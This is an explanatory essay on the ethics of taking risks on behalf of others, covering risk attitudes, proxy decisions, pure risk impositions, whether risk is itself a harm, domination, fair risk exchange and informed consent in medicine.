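# Taking Risks on Behalf of Others: Consent, Imposed Risk and the Standards for Acting for Another Person

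## What does it mean to take a risk on behalf of someone else?

People take a risk on behalf of someone else when they choose between options whose uncertain results will fall mainly on another person. A daughter picks a treatment for her unconscious father, a trustee invests an orphan's inheritance, and a health ministry decides which operation it will pay for. An AI system can now do the same when people let it spend their money. The subject belongs partly to moral philosophy, the study of what people owe one another, and partly to decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty. For a long time both fields neglected it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), moral philosophers by convention judged acts whose results were certain and left the uncertain ones to decision theorists, who accepted the philosophers' moral judgments and combined them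 with probabilities.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, starts from a patient with a life-threatening condition who has to choose between two treatments. Neither affects how well she will live, only how long, and she values each of her remaining years equally. Treatment 1 costs her 2 years of life for certain. Treatment 2 has a 10% chance of costing her 18 years and otherwise costs her nothing. On average, then, she stands to lose:

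- Treatment 1: 1 × 2 = 2 years
- Treatment 2: (0.1 × 18) + (0.9 × 0) = 1.8 years

Treatment 2 is better by a fifth of a year, or about ten weeks. Yet a patient might gladly give up ten weeks to avoid the chance of losing 18 years. Another patient, who values her years in the same way and believes the same probabilities, might take the gamble, and neither would be making an arithmetic mistake.

### Risk, expected value and attitude to risk

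The two sums above are expected values. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

"Risk" is harder to define, because which treatment is riskier depends on the meaning we use. In everyday speech, there is a risk wherever something bad may happen but need not. Treatment 2 carries a risk in that sense, and Treatment 1 does not, because its harm is certain. Many risk analysts instead use the word for the expected value of the harm, a usage that entered their field with a 1975 study of reactor safety. By that measure Treatment 1 is riskier, with an expected harm of 2 years against 1.8. Philosophers mostly keep to the everyday sense, and the first patient's hesitation is a good reason to do so, since she is bothered by the possible loss of 18 years and the average hides how large that loss would be.

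Decision theorists also distinguish choice "under risk", where the probabilities are known, from choice "under uncertainty", where they are not. Outside of dice and coin tosses, hardly anyone knows exact probabilities, so the 10% in Thoma's case is a simplification. It is useful because if the two patients differed about the odds or the value of a year, nobody could tell where their disagreement came from.

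Once the odds and the values are fixed, the patient's choice depends on her risk attitude, which is how much weight she gives to the bad possible outcomes relative to the good ones. A risk-neutral patient goes by expected value alone and takes Treatment 2. A risk-averse patient will give up some expected value for safety, and if she is averse enough, she takes Treatment 1. A risk-seeking patient will give up some expected value for a chance of the best outcome, so she might take Treatment 2 even if its expected loss were a little above 2 years. Economists measure risk attitude by finding the sure loss that a person considers exactly as bad as the gamble. That loss is 1.8 years for the risk-neutral patient and more for a risk-averse one, perhaps 2 or 4 years.

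A person's attitude to risk is separate from what she likes, but the two are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of two coffee drinkers. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than a single cup. The other enjoys a second cup as much as the first, but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a very large possible gain. Offered either one cup for certain or a coin-flip between none and two, both take the one cup. Someone who had seen only that choice and had to order for them could not tell them apart. That person would sooner or later get an order wrong, because a free and certain second cup is worth nothing to the first drinker and as much as the first cup to the other.

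In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), the philosopher Lara Buchak separates three parts of a choice: how much a person values the outcomes, how likely they think each one is, and how willing they are to accept a worse result if things go badly in exchange for a better one if things go well. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, has a formula for the third part. Someone who chooses for another person can be right about the first two and still pick an option that the other person would have refused.

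A risky choice can also be judged either ex post, by the outcome people ended up with, or ex ante, by the prospects before anyone knew the outcome. Suppose an engineer decides not to reinforce a bridge, then sends a single very heavy load across it with a 50% chance of collapse, and the bridge holds. Her decision was good ex post but reckless ex ante. Most people side with the ex ante judgment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes of this example. The two judgments can also differ in Thoma's case. Treatment 2 turns out better than Treatment 1 nine times in ten, so a doctor who imposed it on patients who would have refused it could nearly always point to a better outcome. If she did something wrong, the wrong must lie in the prospects she chose for them.

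### Can both patients be rational?

Thoma reports that a growing number of decision theorists think rationality permits more than one attitude to risk. *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions* (Thoma 2025) defends this view with an example. A sick man who minds every day of his illness equally can shorten it by 45 days for certain, or take a 50% chance of shortening it by 100 days. The gamble would shorten it by 50 days on average. Many people would still choose the certain 45 days, and it is hard to say what mistake they would be making.

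Buchak gives a reason for trusting that reaction. Even if we know how much a person values each outcome and how likely she thinks it is, we still have to combine those numbers into a single verdict on the gamble. Averaging is one way to do it, but on Buchak's view nothing in the values or the probabilities requires it. She still calls some attitudes to risk unreasonable, even when they are rational in the thin sense of being consistent. A woman who never leaves home by car, for fear of an accident, may be consistent, but she gives the worst case too much weight and misses a great deal that is good. The range of reasonable attitudes is narrower than the range of rational ones, though still wide, and Buchak admits that nobody can say exactly where it ends.

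Other decision theorists reject all this. In orthodox expected utility theory, each outcome has a number, its utility, and a rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility. *Risky Business* starts from the oddity that this theory lets people value almost anything, so long as they are consistent, yet requires them to be risk-neutral in pursuing it. Two defenders of the orthodox theory have replied directly to Buchak. Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, argues that people with the preferences Buchak allows can, over a sequence of choices, settle on a plan that does worse than some available alternative whatever happens. Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that hers can, so there is no need to abandon it. Buchak replies that both arguments fail,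 but grants that they reveal some drawbacks of her theory.

This affects the patient who takes Treatment 1 less than one might expect. The orthodox theory rests on axioms, which are rules of consistency among preferences. As Thoma points out, the axioms establish only that a person who obeys them chooses as if she were maximising the expectation of some utility function, not that this function measures how much she values each outcome. A patient who values all her years equally regards the loss of 18 as nine times as bad as the loss of 2. If the loss in utility is more than ten times as large, Treatment 1 has the higher expected utility, and she breaks no axiom by choosing it. So one can agree with Briggs and Pettigrew against Buchak and still let both patients choose as they like. A critic who calls the cautious patient irrational needs a separate argument that utility must match value exactly.

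Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* makes a different kind of argument, specifically about moral choices. An avalanche has trapped ten hikers. One rescue plan will certainly save four, and the other has a 50% chance of saving all ten and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Many people prefer the safe plan, but nearly everyone would prefer the risky one, which saves five on average, as a policy for many such rescues. Zhao also considers a larger version, with 1,000 infected people and a safe response that saves 400. Over a hundred independent repetitions, the risky response has about a 3% chance of saving no more people in total than the safe one.

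Zhao concedes that this figure need not persuade someone who is risk-averse, and that a given emergency may never recur. The argument therefore relies on the long series of different decisions that a person faces over a lifetime, or that people face together. Zhao claims that all but the most risk-averse would want the option with the highest expected value chosen every time in that series, and that this preference should guide each single choice. This seems persuasive for a disaster office that will carry out rescues for decades. It seems less persuasive for Thoma's patient, because if she loses 18 years, it does not help her that the doctor's next nine patients lost nothing.

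### When someone else chooses

When one person makes a risky choice on behalf of another, the one who chooses is the agent and the one she chooses for is the principal. A bystander is anyone else exposed to the risk.

Thoma simplifies the problem by supposing that the agent values the outcomes as the patient does and agrees with her about the odds. These assumptions still don't settle which treatment to pick. A patient choosing for herself could follow her own attitude to risk, but the agent could follow either her own or the patient's, and so far she has no reason to prefer either. Which one she should follow depends largely on how she came to be choosing for the patient.

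Sometimes the agent acts as a proxy, making a choice that was the principal's to make. In an example from Buchak, an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and it is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat will help a spasm a lot but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice does nothing for a spasm and eases a pulled muscle slightly. He could reasonably choose either for himself. But Buchak thinks someone who applies heat without knowing what risks the acquaintance would accept is open to criticism, even if the injury proves to be a spasm and the acquaintance would have chosen heat.

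The moral question about a proxy is whether she has been faithful to the person she represents. This could mean choosing as he would have chosen, or choosing as he would want her to. These can differ, since a cautious man might be content to have a bolder friend act for him. The question is easier if he has left instructions, because a proxy who accepts the role seems to accept a duty to follow them.

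A parent deciding whether a five-year-old may climb a big tree is in a different position, because the decision was never the child's and the child may have no settled attitude to risk for the parent to follow. A health official also makes decisions that never belonged to the people she acts for, but their attitudes to risk are too varied for her to follow them all. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, for example, assesses whether treatments are worth their cost. Such bodies commonly measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, where a year in perfect health counts as one and a year in worse health counts as less. Thoma explains that analysts base these weights on what members of the public say about states of health, and then rank treatments by expected QALYs, which makes the ranking risk-neutral.

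In Thoma's example, two treatments cost the same. One gives every patient 2 QALYs for certain, and the other gives each a 50% chance of 5 QALYs and a 50% chance of none. The official funds the second because it averages 2.5 QALYs, even if every patient would prefer the first. She finds a less extreme case in a 1997 study by Cher, Miyamoto and Lenert of treatment for an enlarged prostate. For an otherwise healthy man of 70, immediate surgery offered more expected QALYs than watchful waiting. But when the researchers assumed mild to moderate risk aversion, waiting became the better option because the operation's immediate dangers counted for more.

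For parents and officials, the first question is what gives them the authority to decide, and in what terms they must justify the decision to those who live with it. Thoma suspects that their duty to defer to people's own attitudes is weaker than a proxy's. Ordinary adults are in the official's position more often than they may notice. Buchak (2026), in the abstract of a talk, gives the examples of choosing which charities to donate to and which policies to vote for. She argues that making a risky choice for another person is closely tied to the problem of distributing benefits and burdens among people, and she compares several principles that would fit this connection, but the matter is still open.

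A man who drives to work acts only for himself, but he exposes everyone he passes to some danger. Those people are bystanders who have not entrusted him with any choice, and he needs either their permission or a reason why he can act without it. The probability of harm alone does not provide that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares throwing a brick from a high building at someone with throwing it without first checking whether anybody is below. The two acts clearly differ morally, but it is far from obvious how to express that difference in a calculation of probabilities. It also matters whether the people at risk have accepted the risk. Yet an absolute right against every added danger would rule out driving altogether. Zhao leaves such cases out of the argument for maximising expected value, setting aside any act that would break a moral rule against imposing a risk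 of harm.

One person can be in more than one of these positions at once. A daughter who speeds to get her father to hospital is choosing for him, and if he is unconscious, she may ask herself how much danger he would have accepted to arrive sooner. She is also endangering the people at the crossings, and he could not have consented for them, however fast he would have wanted her to drive. She will probably hit none of them, and they will never know how fast she was going.

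## What is wrong with a risk that never turns into harm?

A man puts one bullet into a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at his sleeping housemate's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber behind the barrel is empty, and she never finds out. This is a pure risk imposition, meaning that the risk causes no harm and the person exposed to it never notices. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called such risks "pure" in the 1980s, and roulette played on a sleeper has become a stock example. The speeding daughter does something similar to the people at the crossings if she hits nobody and nobody notices her speed.

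Nearly everyone agrees that the man acted wrongly. The philosopher Martin Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, thinks that he also infringed his housemate's rights, and points to three signs of this. The man's enjoyment of the game, however great, could not justify what he did. His housemate, or anyone who saw him, could have used force, even extreme force, to stop him. And unless he had a strong reason or excuse, it would be right to punish him, perhaps severely.

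It is harder to say which right he infringed. People have a right that others not harm them, but he did not harm her. The simplest answer is that people also have a right that others not put them at risk of harm. Smith calls this the Risk Thesis.

### The toaster and the hundred thousand revolvers

The Risk Thesis is too broad because it covers almost everything people do. When a man makes toast, there is a chance, perhaps one in billions, that he will start a fire that kills his neighbour. Surely he doesn't violate his neighbour's rights by making toast. A right strict enough to forbid it would also forbid driving, which philosophers call the paralysis problem. In 1974, Robert Nozick asked how slight the probability of a harm can be and still violate someone's rights, a question the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes.

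An obvious repair is to say that people have a right only against being exposed to a probability of harm above some threshold. Ordinary roulette, at one in six, is far above any plausible threshold, and toast is far below it. Nozick himself found this hard to believe. Those who believe in rights usually say that stealing a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. They set no minimum size for harms that are certain, so it is odd for them to set one for harms that are only possible.

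The threshold also gives strange results. Suppose it is one in 500,000, and the man now has 100,000 revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. He picks one at random, spins the cylinder and fires at his housemate. If each gun has six chambers, her chance of dying is one in 600,000, so under this threshold he has not infringed her right. With enough revolvers, her risk would be lower than the neighbour's risk from the toaster. Yet all three of Smith's signs remain: the man's enjoyment could not justify the game, a witness could knock the gun out of his hand, and he would deserve punishment.

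A case about pollution causes a different kind of trouble. It comes from the philosopher David McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, and Smith retells it. A man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical in secret. He can dump it in a pond that he shares with one neighbour, who then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harmful exposure. Or he can dump it in a river with a million people downstream, each of whom then has a one-in-a-million chance. If the risks to these people are independent of one another, the chances that somebody comes to harm are:

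- Pond: 1/1,000 = 0.1%
- River: 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

(Smith gives the second figure as about 64%.) The average number of victims is one for the river and a thousandth for the pond. These averages hold even if the risks are not independent. If the million people would either all escape or all be harmed, the chance of any harm would drop to one in a million, but that harm would affect all of them, so the average would still be one.

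If the threshold is one in 500,000, the man infringes his neighbour's right by using the pond but infringes nobody's by using the river. Other things being equal, he ought to prefer the river. A polluter could therefore respect everyone's rights by spreading his poison widely enough, which can't be right.

### Does making toast infringe the neighbour's rights?

McCarthy responds by giving up the threshold and accepting the Risk Thesis in full, so that every risk one person imposes on another, however small, infringes a right. The river case then involves a million infringements and the pond case only one, which gives the correct result that the river case is worse.

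To avoid paralysis, McCarthy denies that infringing a right is always wrong. Suppose a man suddenly falls ill and can save his life only by taking a drug from someone else's stockpile, with no time to ask. Taking it infringes the owner's right, but he may do so. On McCarthy's view, an infringement is permissible if the reasons for it sufficiently outweigh the burden on the right's holder. Everyday risks would then be permissible infringements.

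McCarthy's view that rights sometimes give way works well for the drug, where a life is at stake, but less well for toast. If making toast infringes the neighbour's right and is still permissible, the right must weigh less than someone's wish for toast. Critics call this the cheapening of rights. Smith points out that one can accept McCarthy's view and still insist that rights never give way to a small pleasure. The fact that a small pleasure could not justify roulette was one of the signs that roulette infringed a right.

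McCarthy also has to explain why making toast differs from playing roulette with 100,000 revolvers, since on his view both infringe a right, and the probabilities of harm may be equally tiny. Following a suggestion of Thomson's, he appeals to intention. The man with the revolver intends to put his housemate at risk, because that is the point of the game, whereas the man with the toaster only foresees a risk.

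In Smith's counterexample, a man's toaster is broken, and a stranger offers to make him a slice of toast if he will play the 100,000-revolver game on his neighbour. The man only wants toast and has no wish to endanger anyone, but if he accepts, he behaves hardly better than someone who plays for the thrill. Smith doubts the reply one might make, that the man at least uses the risk as a means, because playing the game gets him the toast and the danger is a side effect, just as it is when he uses a toaster. Smith also reverses the example, so that a man who dislikes toast runs his toaster only because it puts his neighbour in some tiny danger. His motive is nasty, but if the neighbour broke the man's fingers to stop him, we would sympathise with the man.

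Nozick looked for the difference in roulette's lack of value to society and in its not being a normal part of people's lives, but that doesn't seem to explain it either. Making toast would be no worse if hardly anyone owned a toaster, and shooting at sleepers would still be unacceptable if it were a village's cherished custom.

### Measuring risk by what would need explaining

Smith's own proposal keeps a threshold but bases it on how much explanation the harm would need, not on how probable the harm is. If the housemate had died in the game with 100,000 revolvers, nobody would need a special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and this one was as normal a place for it as any other. Similarly, any particular set of winning lottery numbers is very improbable, but nobody investigates the lottery when it comes up. If the neighbour had died because of the toaster, people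 would ask how it happened, including whether the wiring was faulty, whether something next to the toaster caught fire, and why nobody raised the alarm.

Smith calls risk in this sense normic risk. It is lower the more abnormal it would be for an action to result in harm, and so the more special explanation the harm would need. He ranks possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could go, by how normal they are. The most normal worlds have rank 0, the next most normal rank 1, and so on. To measure how abnormal a harm would be, he takes the rank of the most normal worlds in which the action causes it and subtracts the rank of the most normal worlds in which someone performs the action. For roulette the result is 0 however many revolvers there are, because the housemate dies in some of the most normal worlds in which the man fires. For toast it is much higher. Smith concludes that people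 have a right that others not act in ways that would make harm to them insufficiently abnormal.

He accepts that probability matters. Each doubling of the number of revolvers halves the probabilistic risk, which is why the game with 100,000 may be less bad than the game with one. But the greatest strength of his account is that it explains why no number of revolvers makes roulette comparable to making toast.

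The normic account of risk also changes the case of the polluter. If it would be normal for somebody downstream to come to harm, then in some normal world a particular person does, so it would be normal for that person to come to harm. A high normic risk to the group therefore always includes a high normic risk to at least one member. By contrast, the probability that someone suffers can be 63% while each person's own probability is one in a million. Smith imagines that the amount of chemical reaching each person varies within a range, and that the top of the range is harmful. If any of them fell ill, that would need no special explanation, so dumping in the river infringes a million rights, compared with one for dumping in the pond.

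But suppose a high fence protects the river and the law punishes trespassers. Anyone who touched the water must have climbed the fence, and that would need explaining. Smith accepts that it may then be better to use the river, even if so many people live downstream that there is still a 63% chance of somebody climbing over and falling ill. In partial defence of this, he says the climber would share responsibility, whereas a man who shoots someone at roulette is fully responsible however unlikely the shot was. To those who still think using the river must be worse, he replies that no acceptable right against risk supports that view, and that they need to look beyond individual rights.

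The defence is not very convincing if the climbers are children, or if the polluter has seen figures showing that a few people get over the fence every year. Smith mentions combining the right he proposes with a right against high probabilities of harm, but that would not help here, because each person's probability of harm is only one in a million.

The problem of paralysis may also return. Car exhaust spreads unevenly through a street, and one neighbour may happen to inhale the most. If a harmful dose from the river would need no special explanation, a harmful dose of exhaust seems to need none either. Every driver would then be imposing the same kind of risk on people in the street, though a very mild one. Smith could reply that such a harm is more abnormal than it looks, but he would need a clearer way of ranking worlds. He grants that the result may depend on how much the description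 of an action includes. For example, a pedestrian's death is a much less abnormal result of "driving home drunk" than of "driving home". He also grants that harder cases need a principled answer.

### Is the risk itself a harm?

All these proposals assume that the sleeper suffered no harm. If the risk was itself a harm to her, the familiar right against harm would already cover her case. It could also give her a claim in tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Adar and Perry (2023) report in *Negligence Without Harm* that courts and scholars often describe harm as a general requirement of tort law, so a victim who has suffered only a risk would seem to have no claim unless the risk counts as a harm.

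In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta (2005) describe a case in which scientists in a hospital accidentally expose a visitor, Jones, to radiation, slightly raising her chance of an incurable cancer. If a court waits to see whether she falls ill, any money will probably come too late to make up for her death. McCarthy has argued that people can owe compensation for the risk alone, whether or not the risk is itself a harm.

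Finkelstein (2003) argues in *Is risk a harm?* that being at risk is itself a harm, distinct from any harm that may result. Her examples include a surgeon who operates drunk and a pilot who flies a full plane without having slept. In her view, the people in their care are harmed even if all goes well. The parties to this debate follow the philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining a harm as a setback to someone's legitimate interests. Finkelstein argues that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so a person who imposes one leaves them worse off.

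The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues from autonomy, a person's ability to shape her own life by choosing among enough acceptable options. If someone lays a trap on a path, a walker loses that path as a safe option even if she never takes it. Oberdiek thinks that imposing a risk can take away safe options in the same way, and that this loss is a harm, though not a physical one.

Rowe replies in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* that a risk cannot affect anyone's interests. He imagines Beth aiming a revolver at Adam, who is sitting on a park bench. She reasonably believes that she has loaded one bullet, but it is a blank. On her evidence, Adam has a one-in-six chance of dying, yet no shot from the gun could have hurt him. The risk exists only in Beth's mind, and Rowe does not see how her belief could set back Adam's interests. A trap is different because it is actually on the path.

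Rowe argues that even objective risks, meaning risks that do not depend on what anyone believes, are not in themselves harms. He describes a machine that spins twenty numbered balls and fires a gun at Adam if number 13 comes out. The risk could harm Adam only while the balls are spinning, because there is no risk before Beth switches the machine on, and the matter is settled once a ball has come out. But suppose a perfect predictor can already tell, as the balls spin, that number 13 won't come out. Someone looking after Adam's interests who knew this would pay nothing to stop the machine. Rowe argues that if the risk were itself a harm, it would be worth paying to remove.

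The legal theorist Stephen Perry had made a similar point about groups. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) gives an example from Perry in which a quarter of the men who breathe a certain toxin at work develop a serious lung disease. In a deterministic world, where earlier causes fix everything that happens, each man either has the features that will make him ill or lacks them. The 25% describes the group and adds nothing to any one man's situation.

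In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, Stefánsson answers Rowe by redefining objective probability as the degree of belief that an ideal reasoner would have if she were as well informed about the relevant facts as anyone could be. Risk in this sense depends on facts about the world, as temperature does. Running can be unsafe for someone because of heat she hasn't measured or a heart condition she doesn't know about. If a perfect predictor knows that number 13 won't come out, the best possible judgement gives it a probability of zero. Adam was therefore never at risk, so the example proves nothing about risks.

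This answers Rowe, but it may not help much in the case of the sleeping housemate. By the time the man pulls the trigger, the cylinder has stopped and the bullet is in a definite place. If an ideal reasoner could know where it is, the housemate faces no risk at that moment, and pulling the trigger does her no harm of the kind Stefánsson describes. To claim that it does, one has to explain why such a reasoner could not know the bullet's position.

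Zhou's *Undesirably risky affairs* defends the unpopular view that people can suffer harm from risks they do not want. But even if some risks are harms, that may not be what makes it wrong to impose them. Bowen's *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* argues that risk is harmful in few cases, if any, and matters morally in far more. Maheshwari's *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (2021) reaches much the same conclusion. Rowe's example of a blank cartridge supports them, since Beth wrongs Adam when she fires at him even though the gun could not have hurt him. In Stefánsson's example, a heart condition is a pure risk for which nobody need be to blame.

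### At another person's mercy

The wrong may instead lie in the relation between the person who imposes the risk and the person who bears it. In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) discuss press reports that, in March 2020, contractors sent janitors to clean rooms in American offices without telling them that people infected with the coronavirus had used the rooms. One janitor, Ms. Carrion, did not catch the virus but said that she would have stayed away had she known. She asked who was guaranteeing her safety.

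Maheshwari and Nyholm call her complaint one of domination. They take the idea from republican political philosophers, above all Philip Pettit, who hold that a person is unfree when someone else can interfere in her life at will and with impunity. A slave with a kind master may do as she likes, but she is unfree because he could change his mind. On this view, imposing even a pure risk can be wrong because it puts someone's safety at another person's discretion. Whether or not she fell ill, Ms. Carrion depended on people who could decide, without asking or even telling her, how much danger she would face.

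It also affects the remedy. Compensating her for the danger would leave her employers free to do the same next week. Maheshwari and Nyholm would rather give people a say in which risks they face, with institutions that can hold the decision-makers to account.

One objection is that the employers already dominated Ms. Carrion because she needed the job, so the risk was only a symptom of that domination. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that domination comes in degrees and covers some areas of life and not others. An employer who controls a cleaner's hours gains a new kind of power over her when he also decides whether she works among the sick.

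Everyday risks are a greater difficulty. People who throw a frisbee in a park, for example, endanger passers-by without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that even if this involves some domination, the benefits usually outweigh it. McCarthy says something similar about toast, and both replies raise the same doubt. If domination is a serious wrong, a game of frisbee seems too little to justify it. The requirement of impunity is also awkward, because Maheshwari and Nyholm count a drunk driver as dominating the people he endangers, even though he may go to prison. They do allow that the conditions for domination can be met to different degrees.

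Their account also does little to explain why it is wrong to impose a risk on a baby or a dog, since neither has the kind of independence that Pettit wants to protect. Playing Russian roulette on a sleeping dog is clearly wrong. Maheshwari and Nyholm grant that in such cases the wrong may be a failure of care. They suggest that there may be no single reason why imposing risks is wrong, which seems likely given the problems with the other accounts.

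### A fair exchange of risks

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the need to live with risks that other people impose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that each person has a defeasible right not to be exposed to risk by others, a right that sufficiently good reasons can override. He calls the question of when they do so the exemption problem. The people who impose risks also have rights. Steigleder points out that a general ban on some risks would restrict freedom of action too much, while a general permission for other risks would leave people's well-being unprotected.

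Hansson's solution relies on exchange. A woman may endanger her neighbour by driving, and in return her neighbour may do the same to her. People also exchange risks of different kinds, so someone who never drives may still benefit from the lorries that stock her shops. On this view, people may expose someone to a risk if they do so within a fair system for exchanging risks and she benefits from that system. Maheshwari and Nyholm would add that the system must not involve domination.

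This handles the earlier cases fairly well. Neighbours are all better off if they let each other make toast. But a risk is not acceptable just because it is mutual, since housemates are no better off for letting each other play Russian roulette, however many revolvers are involved. A rule that let everyone dump poison in rivers would be bad for nearly everyone downstream, however small each polluter's part. For the speeding daughter, the question becomes whether people do better under a rule that allows such drives in an emergency or one that leaves emergency driving to ambulances.

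But Hansson's test does not determine which speed limit a town's residents should choose. Compared with having no cars, a low limit may benefit everybody, and so may a higher limit with more deaths. A blind man faces danger from other people's driving but cannot drive. Hansson's system can include compensation for disadvantages caused by disability, but someone has to decide how much would make the exchange fair.

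Two people can also disagree about whether the same exchange benefits them. Suppose two neighbours have equal use of a car, pose the same small danger to each other and agree about the odds. One thinks the bargain is excellent. The other is more risk-averse and would gladly give up driving if everyone else did too. Both attitudes may be reasonable, so whether the system benefits the second neighbour depends on whose attitude to risk one uses to judge it. One could ask for her consent, but if her refusal settled the matter, any single resident could stop everyone in town from driving.

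## When does consent make a risk permissible?

Consent is easiest to understand in medicine, where philosophers have studied it most, because a patient who refuses an operation decides only for herself, while a resident who refuses to let anyone drive decides for the whole town. In medicine, consent can completely change the moral character of an act. A surgeon and an attacker may make the same cut, but *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values* (MacLean 2012) holds that informed consent distinguishes life-saving surgery from assault with a deadly weapon, as it distinguishes employment from servitude.

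The surgeon's patient, though, agrees to a cut that is certain to happen. It is less obvious what someone agrees to when she accepts a 10% chance of losing 18 years of life, or a chance that nobody can quantify.

### What makes consent valid

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person's consent is valid when she is competent to decide, has received the relevant information, understands it and agrees voluntarily. Her consent covers only a particular act under a particular description. A patient who agrees to have her appendix removed has not agreed to an experimental procedure while she is unconscious.

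Bioethicists tend to require more competence when an intervention is riskier. That seems sensible, but it creates a danger for patients with unusual attitudes to risk, because a doctor may conclude that a patient who turns down the option with the better average outcome cannot reason. Thoma's cautious patient turns down that option, yet she reasons perfectly well. A fair test of competence would assess whether a patient can understand the odds and the outcomes, whichever treatment she picks. If she can't, or if she is a small child, somebody else has to decide for her.

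Courts have used three standards for what a doctor must disclose: what doctors customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, and what this particular patient would find relevant given her own values. The choice of standard matters in Thoma's Treatment 2. A doctor who says only that the treatment shortens life by 1.8 years on average is telling the truth but omitting the possible loss of 18 years, which any reasonable patient would want to know about. Under the third standard, a very cautious patient might also be entitled to hear about much less likely dangers.

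However, telling people about every danger has drawbacks. Long consent forms are harder to understand, and warning a patient about a symptom can lead her to develop it because she expects it, which doctors call the nocebo effect. Where this effect is severe and unavoidable, most philosophers who have discussed it would let the doctor withhold some of the information.

People often misunderstand even a clear explanation. Many participants in medical trials don't take in the statistics or don't realise that they might receive a placebo, so they overestimate the benefits and underestimate the risks. Some philosophers think these participants' consent is still valid if the researchers gave them a fair opportunity to understand. Others think it is valid if the participants know how little they have understood and choose to go ahead anyway.

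Nobody can disclose a probability that nobody knows. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* discusses Miguel, who receives an experimental vaccine. The paper points out that the trial exists to discover new facts about the vaccine's safety, yet we usually think people can validly consent to such trials.

The validity of consent depends partly on how the person asking for it behaves, as well as on what the person giving it knows. Suppose two patients take a drug that has a 10% chance of damaging their kidneys. One patient's doctor knows the risk and hides it. The other patient's doctor is running the drug's first trial and doesn't know the risk. Neither patient knows it either, but only the first doctor has deceived anyone.

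The second doctor should still disclose that there is no figure. "We know of no serious side effects" is misleading if nobody has looked for any. Even an informed guess can be badly wrong. *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies* (Kalimuddin, Waickman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Thailand whose researchers chose a weakened strain of dengue virus because they expected it to cause only a rash and detectable virus in the blood. Four of the first five volunteers developed symptoms consistent with dengue. Someone who joins a trial like that relies more on the researchers' judgement than on any figure, and she ought to know that. She might reasonably accept a known 10% chance of illness but refuse one that the researchers only think is about 10%.

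As for voluntariness, most philosophers think coercion involves a threat: if the person refuses, she will end up much worse off than she is now or ought to be. A harder case is a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a dangerous trial. Nobody has threatened him, but he has no decent alternative, so some people conclude his consent is involuntary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same reasoning would apply to a rich woman who must take a very unpleasant drug or die, and surely her doctor may give it to her. One way to separate these cases from robbery is to ask whether the offer unfairly reduces the person's options. A mugger takes away his victim's option of keeping both her money and her life, whereas the trial gives the poor man an option he did not have. This is mostly convincing, though the researchers could make his choice freer by giving him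 the drug whether or not he joins.

### Silence and imagined agreement

People can consent without speaking or writing. A patient who sees a nurse approaching with a syringe and holds out her arm has given tacit consent to a blood test. Her gesture counts as actual consent because it has a conventional meaning and she could easily have pulled her arm away. Her consent justifies the blood test and its small, familiar risks, but it would not justify injecting her with an experimental drug.

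Walking beside a road does not amount to tacit consent to the everyday risk of traffic, because no convention gives walking that meaning. Tacit consent also requires a way of refusing that isn't too burdensome, and people who wanted to refuse this risk would have to stay indoors.

Hypothetical consent is the agreement that someone would have given if asked. Doctors rely on it when an unconscious patient needs emergency treatment and they cannot find out her wishes in time. They often call it "presumed consent". This is more plausible if they mean that she would probably agree if she were awake, but the term can misleadingly suggest that she has probably agreed already, when she has not.

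In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch explains why an agreement someone never made can matter by distinguishing two concerns that people group together under "autonomy". Sovereignty is having the final say over a matter, and nonalienation is, roughly, living a life that fits one's own values. Treating an unconscious woman as she would have wanted can serve nonalienation, but not sovereignty, because she had no say. This is why a guess about what someone would accept doesn't override what they have actually decided. If a competent Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds, doctors may not give him one even if most people in his position would want it.

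Risk weakens hypothetical consent in another way. A woman who is bleeding to death would almost certainly agree to treatment. But if her doctors must choose between a safe operation with a modest benefit and a dangerous one with a better average outcome, they can't infer which she would want from the fact that she would want treatment. Asking what most people would choose doesn't help much, since she could reasonably choose differently.

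### Agreeing to a risk and agreeing to the harm

Suppose Thoma's patient chooses Treatment 2 and is the unlucky one in ten. She accepted the chance of losing 18 years, so she cannot complain that the doctor forced that risk on her. But she did not agree to lose those years. If the doctor sees the damage beginning and could stop it with an injection, her acceptance of the odds does not permit him to withhold the injection. A kidney donor, by contrast, agrees to the loss itself, so her surgeon has no duty to save the kidney for her.

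Accepting a risk from one source also doesn't mean accepting it from every source. A patient who signs a consent form listing heavy bleeding as a complication has accepted the dangers of careful surgery. If her surgeon is drunk and she bleeds heavily, she can still complain, even though the form listed bleeding.

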